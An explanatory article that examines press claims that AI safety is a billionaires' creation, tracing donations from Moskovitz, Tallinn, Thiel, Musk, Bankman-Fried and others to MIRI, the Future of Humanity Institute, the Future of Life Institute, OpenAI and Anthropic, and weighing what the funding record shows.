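# AI safety as a billionaires' project: the press investigations and the funding record

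## What is the claim, and who are the people in it?

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Very few people worked on it before the mid-2010s. The field now has institutes, advocacy groups and training programs, and philanthropy has paid for much of that growth. From 2022 on, journalists described AI safety as the creation of a few technology billionaires, chiefly Elon Musk, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried. Reporters traced the donors' money to research groups and think tanks, and a 2023 Politico investigation traced it to staff in the US Congress and federal agencies.

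People who call AI safety a billionaires' project mean different things. Some mean that rich men invented the field, some that rich men keep it going, and others that the donors used it to get the laws they wanted or to make money. These claims need different evidence, and most of that evidence is financial.

### The vocabulary

Technical AI safety researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (which they call "alignment"), understand what happens inside the systems, and test them for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons. AI safety policy work is mostly about rules for the companies that build the most powerful systems.

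AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms of AI systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and lost privacy. Its best-known studies examined real products, such as a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients. The line between AI ethics and AI safety is blurry. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic history of the donors and the groups they fund, lists privacy, manipulation, misinformation and independent auditing among the concerns that both sides may share.

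Still, the two camps rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83 percent of ties joined people from the same camp. Critics from the ethics side also argue that worry about future catastrophe diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI already harms. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted accepted papers at ten leading conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics.

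An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. Plenty of AI safety work concerns smaller disasters, but most of the early donors gave because of existential risk.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Many effective altruists give to malaria prevention or work to improve the lives of farm animals. Part of the movement prioritizes existential risk because it holds that even a small chance of losing the whole future outweighs most present problems. According to Campos and Schiff, that part became influential and even dominant among funders of work on extreme AI risks.

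### The six donors

Musk made his first fortune at the payments company PayPal and a far larger one at Tesla and SpaceX. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit working on risks from advanced AI, and helped found OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. He has since built an AI business that competes with OpenAI. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund most of the grants made by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his money as a co-founder of Skype. He later co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and he provides much of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program.

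Thiel, another PayPal founder and an early investor in Facebook, was once the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, and it was among the first organizations to work on extinction risk from AI. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and Thiel became the company's first investor. Bankman-Fried grew rich from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and set up a fund that gave to AI safety and other causes until FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a very large amount of cryptocurrency in 2021.

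"Billionaire" is a slightly loose word for this group. When Kahn (2020) profiled Tallinn for *Fortune* in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, the available estimate of his wealth was $900 million. More important, the six did different things. Moskovitz and Tallinn have financed organized grantmaking year after year, while Thiel was involved mainly in the early period and Bankman-Fried for less than a year.

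### How Open Philanthropy began

Moskovitz's money reaches the field through an organization that grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence that they save or improve the most lives per dollar. Tuna and Moskovitz started Good Ventures, a foundation, in 2011, and it partnered with GiveWell that year. According to Alexander Berger, now chief executive of the resulting organization, the partners wanted to know what someone with billions of dollars should fund to do the most good. Berger wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that GiveWell's method could not answer that because it favored areas that already had a lot of evidence. The new venture, first called GiveWell Labs and then Open Philanthropy, would also consider long shots.

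Its staff chose causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and whether a funder could make progress on it. Risk from advanced AI did well on the first two criteria. Berger recalled that in 2015 the staff thought the danger was underappreciated and found very few people thinking hard about it, so they funded research centers and training. Karnofsky led the AI program and, for years, the organization.

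Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in June 2017, though the two still share board members (GiveWell 2017). Tuna chairs Open Philanthropy and sits on GiveWell's board. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, has no staff, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a profile of Tuna by Stanford's center on philanthropy (Stanford PACS). Open Philanthropy's employees therefore do the searching and vetting, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, linking the new name to its wish to serve more donors (Coefficient Giving 2025). That year it directed over $200 million from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz.

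AI safety is one of about a dozen causes on the organization's list, so its total giving, about $7 billion so far, is a poor measure of what it has spent on AI. About half of the $2 billion it expected to give in 2026 was for GiveWell's global health charities, according to *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, an article on the technology news site TNW.

### Grants, shares, pledges and recommendations

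Press totals often add grants and equity investments together. A grant is a gift for a stated purpose, which the recipient does not repay and which gives the donor no ownership. An equity investment buys shares, and the investor gains if the company's value rises. Tallinn's investment firm held just under 9 percent of Faculty, a London AI business, when he separately gave the company cryptocurrency worth roughly $750,000 for research on making AI fair, private, robust and explainable. Kahn thought the gift unusual enough to write about. Only the shares could earn Tallinn money directly, but the gift could also serve his interests because his firm owned part of the company.

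A private foundation's annual distributions may also include money that it expects to get back. US law requires private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their assets a year, and the law firm Nutter explains in *The Real Impact (Fall 2026)* (2026) that "program-related investments", which serve a charitable purpose, count toward that minimum. Anderson and Brown (2026) note in *A grant isn’t always the right tool* that these investments can be loans or shares and that few foundations use them.

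OpenAI opened in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Thiel and others, but has since said it received a little over $130 million in donations. Campos and Schiff write that Musk donated the $1 billion, and many news stories have said much the same. Pledges of shares are even harder to count because their value changes. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported in November 2026 that the AI company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity in it. The dollar value will depend on the share price when they sell or donate.

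A grant recommendation is advice to someone else to pay. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member investigates a possible recipient, usually for one to three months, and senior staff decide whether to approve the grant. Coefficient then sends a formal recommendation to the organization that holds the money, which may be the Good Ventures Foundation or a public charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That organization does its own legal checks before paying. More than 99.5 percent of the grants that Coefficient's staff approve are funded, so a reporter who treats its "recommended" grants as "paid" will rarely be wrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are less settled. It published its 2026 recommendations on September 30, withdrew one three days later, and had lowered the total by about $1.4 million by mid-October.

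Double counting is another risk. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that itself moves donations to AI safety projects, warns that some money appears in more than one row of its table because funders give to other funders. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, Moskovitz supplied $29 million and Tallinn $34 million. A reporter who credited the whole round to Tallinn, the fund's original backer, would report nearly double his actual contribution.

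There are several legitimate ways to total even one funder's giving in one year. The 2025 grants listed under Coefficient's AI fund add up to $324 million. Coefficient itself says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and building up the field. The total is $409 million if one includes a second fund for global catastrophic risks in general, as Manifund does.

### Four claims and what would settle them

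The boldest claim is that billionaires created AI safety. Supporting it would require evidence that donors came up with the research questions, founded the first organizations, or drew in researchers who had no prior interest in the subject. Evidence that people were already doing the work before large gifts arrived would count against it. Roytburg and Miller trace the field's ideas to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) finds older roots for AI safety and AI ethics in safety engineering and the study of technology, with both taking formal shape from the mid-2010s. Coefficient says it "jumpstarted the field" from 2015. Both accounts can be true, so a story that says billionaires "created" AI safety should specify whether it means they came up with the ideas or built a profession around them.

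To test whether the field depends on the donors' money, one would need to know what share of each group's income comes from each donor, and whether governments, universities or AI companies would step in if that donor left. The collapse of FTX was close to an experiment, because it removed a major funder within days. Berger conceded some dependence to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Asked whether organizations like Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, would exist without philanthropy, he answered that they "clearly would not". That is much stronger evidence about independent nonprofits than about the safety teams inside AI companies, whose employers pay them.

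Showing that money bought influence over policy is harder. A grant to a think tank, followed by a law the think tank favored, proves very little. The case gets stronger with each further link, such as a donor-funded person in the policy meetings, a draft in that person's words, or an official who changed position afterwards. It gets weaker if officials already held the view, if the policy had plenty of other backers, or if the donors spent heavily and lost.

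Campos and Schiff explain why even grantmakers struggle to judge what a grant did. Its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the second. Their example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which critics within the field say sped up a dangerous race. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety. If people who know the grant well cannot agree on its effect, outsiders should be wary of confident claims that funding changed a senator's vote.

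Scholars have not established whether money shifted governments toward AI safety. Silva states that political and monetary influence did, but Silva's study measured conference papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares the research of the two camps, leaves the influence of private funding and lobbying an open question.

The last claim is that the donors stand to profit. Proving it requires showing both that a donor owns something, such as shares in an AI company, and that the rules the donor supports would make it more valuable. The usual example is licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to develop advanced AI and could keep smaller competitors out. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Share registers and company filings can settle what a donor owns.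 Showing that the donor would gain takes an argument about who would bear the costs of a particular rule, since strict regulation could also hurt the donor's company.

Evidence that donors had sold or given away their stakes would count against the claim, as would a record of backing rules that cost them money. Coefficient Giving took a step of this kind in October 2026, when it said it would by default donate any shares it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bed nets. The policy does not cover AI shares that Coefficient's donors may hold themselves, which the accusation is mostly about.

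## How did the press come to describe AI safety as a billionaires' project?

In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon despite $11 million of support from a political action committee that Bankman-Fried had set up. Flynn had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center on existential risk, and had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. One local called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". That October, Rebecca Ackermann's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), in MIT Technology Review, opened with his defeat and then turned to the rich men funding the movement behind him.

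Flynn ran on economic growth and preparation for pandemics and other disasters, and Ackermann mentions no AI policy in the platform. The race is good evidence that Bankman-Fried would spend heavily to get an ally into Congress, but it is no evidence about AI law. Ackermann linked the race to AI law through longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a leading priority today. Longtermists worry about engineered pandemics and runaway AI because both could threaten the far future.

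Ackermann's account of the AI money relied mostly on grant totals and donor lists. Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to work on risks from advanced AI. Donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute included Buterin, the Thiel Foundation, Tallinn and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Ackermann also included Musk, mainly because Musk had described his own companies as philanthropy.

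The interpretation came from interviews. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge center that Tallinn co-founded, said that a small number of funders "either consciously or unconsciously select for the ideas that most resonate". Kemp knew that world from the inside and had co-written a paper criticizing it, so his testimony is informed but not neutral. Ackermann went further, concluding that effective altruism is a conservative project that hands decisions to a small set of technocrats. Grant totals can't establish that, and the article is best read as a mix of reporting and argument.

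A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, annotated Ackermann's article in *A response to Rebecca Ackermann's “Inside effective altruism”* and counted 13 false and 24 misleading claims. The annotator thought Ackermann had written in good faith. Some of the forum's objections were about fairness more than fact, such as the complaint that every donor, including the ones Ackermann praised, favors groups that share the donor's outlook. Other members disagreed with the annotator, and one thought it more than fair to treat the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, as representative of the movement. Ackermann made at least one factual error, calling MacAskill a Cambridge philosopher when he taught at Oxford, and the article carries no correction notice.

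### The fall of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, less than four weeks after Ackermann's article came out. Until then, Bankman-Fried's fortune had mostly helped the movement's reputation. Profiles mentioned that he drove a Toyota Corolla and meant to give his billions away, and Ackermann reported his plan to donate up to $1 billion by the end of 2022.

Journalists were already writing about the donors before FTX collapsed, but whether a rich man has too much say over a research field is a matter of opinion. After the collapse they could ask about a possible crime, whether Sam Bankman-Fried had taken his customers' money, and about what the people who had accepted his gifts had known. *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* (Tiku, 2022) raised those questions about effective altruism in the Washington Post six days after the bankruptcy. Its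 subtitle described the movement as "backed by Silicon Valley billionaires".

Nitasha Tiku had ample evidence of ties between Bankman-Fried and the movement. MacAskill had met Bankman-Fried, then a student, and urged him to get rich in order to give the money away. The first hires at Bankman-Fried's trading firm and its first $50 million came from the movement. MacAskill then advised the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant program, whose largest grants went to two organizations that MacAskill also advised. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice charity, had laughed off the idea that Bankman-Fried's pledge might be insincere. Most of this came from public sources: a profile that one of FTX's investors had commissioned, podcasts, forum posts and campaign-finance data. Tiku also interviewed two critics, the philosopher Émile P. Torres and Carla Zoe Cremer, an Oxford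 doctoral student and Kemp's co-author. MacAskill and Bankman-Fried did not respond to requests for comment, though Tiku quoted MacAskill's public condemnation of Bankman-Fried at length.

In the passage most relevant to AI safety, Tiku wrote that Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's ideas "might have remained a mostly intellectual exercise" without a handful of Silicon Valley tycoons. This is a careful version of the billionaire claim, since Tiku grants that the thinkers came first and credits the donors with the scale of what followed. The evidence is that Musk gave $10 million in 2015 and many new organizations followed. That is consistent with the claim, but it could also have happened if interest was growing anyway because AI was getting better.

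Tiku's totals also complicate the idea that effective altruism had moved on from the poor. Open Philanthropy had given $728.8 million to global health and development, nearly three times the $255.8 million it had given to AI risk. Tiku compared the AI figure with the $4.9 million given for South Asian air quality, a program so small that AI looks dominant beside it. Tiku and Ackermann both cited an estimate that effective altruism had $46 billion behind it, which most readers would take as money in hand. Open Philanthropy's AI grants up to then came to about half of one percent of that amount.

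A few months later Crary (2023), in an opinion essay for the journal Radical Philosophy, dated a change in "the public mood" to mid-November 2022. Part of the reason for the change is surely that Bankman-Fried had been a leading funder of the movement, the lead investor in an AI company and one of the Democrats' biggest donors, having spent nearly $36 million on the midterm elections. A reporter looking into any one of these roles would soon come across the others.

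### Gebru's argument about money and research

On November 30, 2022, while FTX was still in the headlines, Wired published Timnit Gebru's opinion essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. Gebru had co-led Google's team on ethical AI, and she wrote that she lost that job over a well-known paper she co-wrote on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the essay, she named seven billionaires who had put significant money into preventing an AI apocalypse: Musk, Buterin, Delo, Tallinn, Thiel, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

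She argued, roughly, that effective altruists believe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, is probably inevitable, so they fund companies that build it in order to make sure it turns out well. Musk and Thiel backed OpenAI in 2015, OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and other companies then raced to build larger models. In her account, the race produced systems that spread hateful text and disinformation, and marginalized people bore the harm. She also wrote that "research priorities follow the funding", and argued that the same money drew students and researchers toward work on an AI apocalypse, through campus grants, courses at universities such as Stanford and $100,000 in prizes for papers at a workshop that the FTX Future Fund sponsored.

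Gebru relied on company announcements, linked news reports and two decades of work in Silicon Valley, and she quoted no donor or grant recipient. The essay is strongest on OpenAI, since Musk and Thiel helped launch it and critics inside AI safety have made a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy's grant to the company. But some of the other examples don't fit. Gebru presents Meta's science model Galactica and Stability AI's image generator as products of the race, but she names no effective altruist backer for either.

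Gebru's claim about research priorities is harder to assess, because evidence that donors offered money and prizes doesn't show that researchers changed subject as a result. Silva's later count found very few safety papers at leading conferences in 2020, two years before the essay, so there was little sign then that donors had captured the field as a whole. Safety's share then grew quickly, which is consistent with what Gebru feared, but ChatGPT arrived in the same period and gave everyone a new reason to care about safety. Her argument has lasted. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that works on present-day harms, accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects that longtermism and effective altruism "receive outsized resources".

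### Did three billionaires pay for Anthropic?

Gebru wrote that Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $704 million "just last year", mostly from effective altruist billionaires like Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

The total is right, but it covers two investment rounds. Anthropic (2021) announced the first, of $124 million, in May 2021. Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The second raised $580 million. According to Anthropic, Bankman-Fried led it, and Tallinn and Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported the second round on April 29, 2022, so only the first took place "last year".

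Neither announcement gives any individual's share, so the company's own statements did not show who paid most of the $704 million. In November 2022, as FTX collapsed, Bloomberg described a balance sheet on which Bankman-Fried's companies listed a $500 million investment in Anthropic. If that is the amount they paid, they provided about 71 percent of the total.

So Gebru was right about "most", but almost entirely because of Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz appears only in the first round, which raised less than 18 percent of the money. Tallinn took part in both rounds, but the announcements don't give his amounts. Readers who took the three as roughly equal backers would be badly misled, especially about Moskovitz, who is the main donor to the field today.

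All of the money bought shares, which might earn a large profit, and Anthropic said it would spend the larger sum on infrastructure for large-scale experiments. Anthropic calls itself an AI safety company, and it also builds AI models. Counting the $704 million as spending on AI safety gives a total several times larger than counting only grants.

The forum member who reposted Gebru's essay called it misinformation and proposed a database of such articles. The member did not list any errors, not even the one about the date, so Wired had no specific mistake to correct. Another member thought the database was a bad idea that would make effective altruists look paranoid. A third rejected Gebru's view that financial interests had taken over safety research, but still urged the movement to work on the harms she cared about, such as the carbon emissions from training AI and the treatment of workers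 who label data.

### Musk and the pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,800 people had signed by the end of the week, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Reporters then looked into who funded the institute.

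Press reports differed on who was behind the Future of Life Institute. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, called it "funded and advised by Elon Musk". Fortune (2023) introduced it through its co-founders, the physicist Max Tegmark and Tallinn. ThePrint reported that the Musk Foundation was its primary funder, citing the European Union's transparency register, where organizations that lobby EU institutions describe their own finances. The register is a reasonable source, but each entry covers a particular financial year, and the institute had also received Buterin's huge gift of cryptocurrency in 2021.

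Reuters repeated the claim on March 31 in a story about four researchers who objected to the letter's use of their work. The current version of Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* keeps "Musk-backed" in its headline but begins with a notice that the Musk Foundation is "a major, not the primary donor". A copy updated on April 5 already includes the notice. The old wording survives in copies that were never updated, such as the one published under the same headline in 2023 by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. This is the clearest case in the coverage of an outlet correcting a fact about a donor.

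Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-author on the language-model paper, told Reuters that the letter set priorities that benefit the institute's supporters. Tegmark said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, and found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow a competitor. Tegmark is hardly neutral, but a gift from eight years earlier is weak evidence about who wrote a letter, and Bengio and Russell had no obvious stake in Musk's quarrel with OpenAI. Mitchell's criticism doesn't really depend on Musk having written the letter. In her view, people who worry about the far future decide what counts as urgent, and present harms get less attention as a result.

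### The money on campus

Tiku returned to the subject in July 2023 with a long story about students, reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The Post's subtitle described "a billionaire-backed movement" recruiting students "to fight killer AI". Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a talent pipeline and had set up a fellowship for student leaders. The fellowship could pay a student $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 toward health insurance, and a group could claim up to $100,000 in expenses.

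Tiku's article had more firsthand reporting than any of the earlier pieces. She interviewed Paul Edwards and Steve Luby, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction and had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for a research program. She also followed Gabriel Mukobi, who ran a student group on AI safety, and read his emails and blog posts. In one post, Mukobi drew his recruitment plan as a tree and advised against seeking out "unaligned AI professors". Tiku also noted that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic. But not everyone in the story fit its headline. Luby, an epidemiologist, had come to find the warnings persuasive, and Mukobi had doubted them at first. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, but he now saw room for the subject.

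In a comment on Lizka's forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an Open Philanthropy employee accepted the half-billion figure, provided it also counted grants for effective altruism and existential risk that were only partly about AI. This is consistent with Tiku's November article, which gave $255.8 million for AI and $234 million for building up effective altruism, a total of just under $490 million. The employee added that under 5 percent of the total, or less than $25 million, had gone to student groups and courses. The $80,000 was the maximum for someone who took a year off to organize full-time in an expensive city, and most grants were far smaller. One organizer's typical budget was about $7,500, mostly for food, books and a retreat.

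The numbers were correct, but anyone who took half a billion dollars to be the cost of the campus clubs would have been far off. Tiku's sentence said the sum also covered think tanks, prizes and research funding. The employee thanked Tiku for hearing the organization out before publication, and the story quotes its spokesman, Mike Levine, who argued that biased algorithms and rogue AI share a root problem, which is that systems do not do what their programmers intend. Nobody asked for a correction. On the forum, one reader thought the story was pretty supportive, while another complained about words like "enthralled" and "theoretical".

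### Downing Street and the OpenAI boardroom

By the autumn of 2023, press coverage had shifted from donors and students to governments. In September, an article in Politico's European edition linked Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's new interest in AI safety to Silicon Valley and effective altruism, weeks before Britain hosted an international AI safety summit. Politico's better-known investigation of donor-paid staff in Washington followed in October.

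Others in Britain picked up the theme. Byline Times (2023) found adherents of effective altruism on the government's AI taskforce and inferred that the taskforce "may make decisions that sideline public safety and prosperity". *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), a report by the campaign group The Citizens that cites the Politico article, examined the business ties of Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak whose company, Entrepreneur First, took investment from two founders of DeepMind in 2017.

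The accusation that officials share a philosophy is different from the accusation that an adviser has financial links to a company with an interest in the rules. The second is easier to document and would matter even if nobody involved had any connection to effective altruism. The British government launched the taskforce with £100 million of public money, according to its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, so any donor influence would have had to come through the people it hired.

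OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days. Three days after the firing, *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023), a commentary in Fortune's crypto newsletter, compared Altman's fall to Sam Bankman-Fried's a year earlier. The comparison is not very informative, because Bankman-Fried was accused of taking customers' money, while Altman had lost a board vote.

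The news site Semafor made a more specific case, according to *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete that disputes it. Semafor said that people with "deep ties" to effective altruism held three of the six seats on OpenAI's board, and that the movement's inexperience and insularity helped to explain the debacle. Effective altruists objected that one director, Quora founder Adam D'Angelo, had no such ties. They also thought Semafor had misrepresented Tallinn as turning against the movement, when he had only said that the world should not rely on voluntary governance of this kind.

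If the objection about D'Angelo is right, only two of the six directors had the ties, too few to fire anyone on their own. The end of the crisis also fits the billionaire story poorly, because the board that the effective altruists sat on lost. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the nonprofit was "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism", which is close to the opposite of control by philanthropists.

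The simpler version spread anyway. In December, spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023), an opinion article in a British magazine with little sympathy for Gebru's politics, credited her and Torres with naming the "weirdos" who had captured Westminster. Where Tiku had written "might have", it asserted that without the cash of billionaires such as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, these subcultures "would have languished in obscurity".

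## Who founded AI safety, and who paid for it?

The dates and sizes of donations are the best check on the claim that AI safety would have stayed obscure without billionaires. The field's oldest organization had existed for more than five years before the first recorded support from any of the six donors. Their first gifts to it were also tiny compared with what came later.

### The Singularity Institute

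Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on July 27, 2000. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on Timelines, an independent wiki, the founders gave its purpose on their tax forms as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so they meant to build the AI as well as make it safe. Campos and Schiff date the institute's turn toward countering the dangers of AI to 2005, but Yudkowsky was already interested in safety by 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*.

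Thiel became involved with the institute at the end of 2005. Over two months that winter, he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and he joined the institute's board of advisors before the drive ended. He and the Thiel Foundation remained important to the institute until 2015. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a public list last updated in April 2026, lists the foundation's total as $1,627,000, enough to pay one or two researchers over ten years. Campos and Schiff call Thiel the lead donor, which seems fair for those years.

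Tallinn's first recorded gift was also a matching one. Around the end of 2010, he and Edwin Evans, a company founder, matched donations up to $125,000. His direct gifts now total $1.63 million, almost exactly the same as Thiel's, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mostly funds, has added $3.4 million. The early sums were small, but they mattered because the institute was fragile. In 2009, two former employees stole $118,803 from it, more than Thiel had offered in his first matching drive.

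MIRI counts 4,813 contributors in all. Some were rich, like the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb, who gave $500,000 worth of tokens in 2014. Others included Loren Merritt, a video software programmer who has given $750,000, and dozens of people who gave between $5,000 and $50,000. More than 300 people gave to the 2017 fundraiser, which raised $2.5 million, though nearly a third came from Buterin.

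MIRI's largest donor may be an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who gave in 2018 and 2021. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists this person first among its biggest contributors, ahead of Open Philanthropy, which gave $15.9 million. The 2021 gift was probably the $15.6 million in tokens that MIRI announced that May, on condition that it spend no more than $2.5 million a year until 2024. Press lists of AI safety's billionaires leave this donor out because the donor's identity isn't public.

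### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Campos and Schiff give the year as 2003, but that is a mistake. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives 2005, and Anders Sandberg worked there almost from the start. (An Oxford ethics center that shared its offices did open in 2003, which may explain the slip.)

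The founding money for the Future of Humanity Institute came from James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom had heard that Martin wanted to fund research on the future and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift paid for a few people at the institute for three years.

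Sandberg lists the funding that followed. The Oxford school that Martin endowed gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid £0.9 million for joint research on whether insurers' shared catastrophe models might all fail at once. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. The total was roughly £4.2 million over a decade. Sandberg doesn't name the individuals, so they could include one or more of the six donors, but their gifts made up less than a fifth of the money.

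Early on, the institute did little work on AI. Its first big project, which the European Union funded, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

According to Sandberg, unrestricted money was scarce early on, so staff sometimes did less relevant research "just to pay the bills". Gebru's point that research priorities follow the funding holds for Oxford, but in the early years it was public bodies and an insurer that pulled researchers away from their own interests, while rich donors let them study existential risk.

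Martin, whom the press stories never mention, is the best evidence for a modest version of the billionaire claim. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer topics that have prestige and a track record and fit within one discipline, and that the institute had none of these advantages when it began. It probably needed a wealthy outsider to get started. But Bostrom was writing about existential risks by 2001, and he was the one who went looking for money.

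### Musk's $10 million and OpenAI's $1 billion

Tallinn, Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014, according to Wikipedia's article on the institute. Tallinn was the donor among them, and the other four were not known for their money, though Krakovna has given $33,104 to MIRI.

In 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, about six times what the Thiel Foundation gave MIRI over a decade. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for AI safety in an article for Asterisk, a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute distributed money to researchers through competitive grants, and Bostrom's institute received $1.8 million in the first round. The grants allowed several researchers who already had jobs and research subjects in 2014 to hire staff.

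Donors paid only about 13 percent of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI in 2015. OpenAI has said that less than $45 million came from Musk, which is less than four and a half times the $10 million he gave the Future of Life Institute.

Campos and Schiff write that the OpenAI donations far exceeded all earlier philanthropy related to AI safety, which is true even if we count only the roughly $130 million that OpenAI received. But OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence, and it has not published how much of the donations it spent on safety research. It certainly spent some, since Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led a safety team there before Amodei left to start Anthropic and Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Counting all the donations as AI safety funding also includes money spent on the computers and engineers that made OpenAI's models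 more powerful.

### Open Philanthropy and the people it learned from

The field's largest funder was slow to give. In June 2010, readers were asking its forerunner, GiveWell, whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) says its writer knew only what could be learned from two blogs, Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias, and from talking to the institute's president. Yudkowsky had started Less Wrong, and Overcoming Bias began as a group blog at Bostrom's institute, so everything GiveWell knew about the subject came from people already working on it.

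In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 despite "strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed". In October 2017 it granted MIRI another $3.75 million over three years and gave two reasons. A machine learning researcher whom it rated as outstanding had written a very favorable review of a MIRI paper, and it now made enough grants in the area that this one would not look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. In 2020 it granted MIRI $7.7 million over two years, about $1.5 million of which came from Ben Delo, the BitMEX co-founder, rather than Good Ventures.

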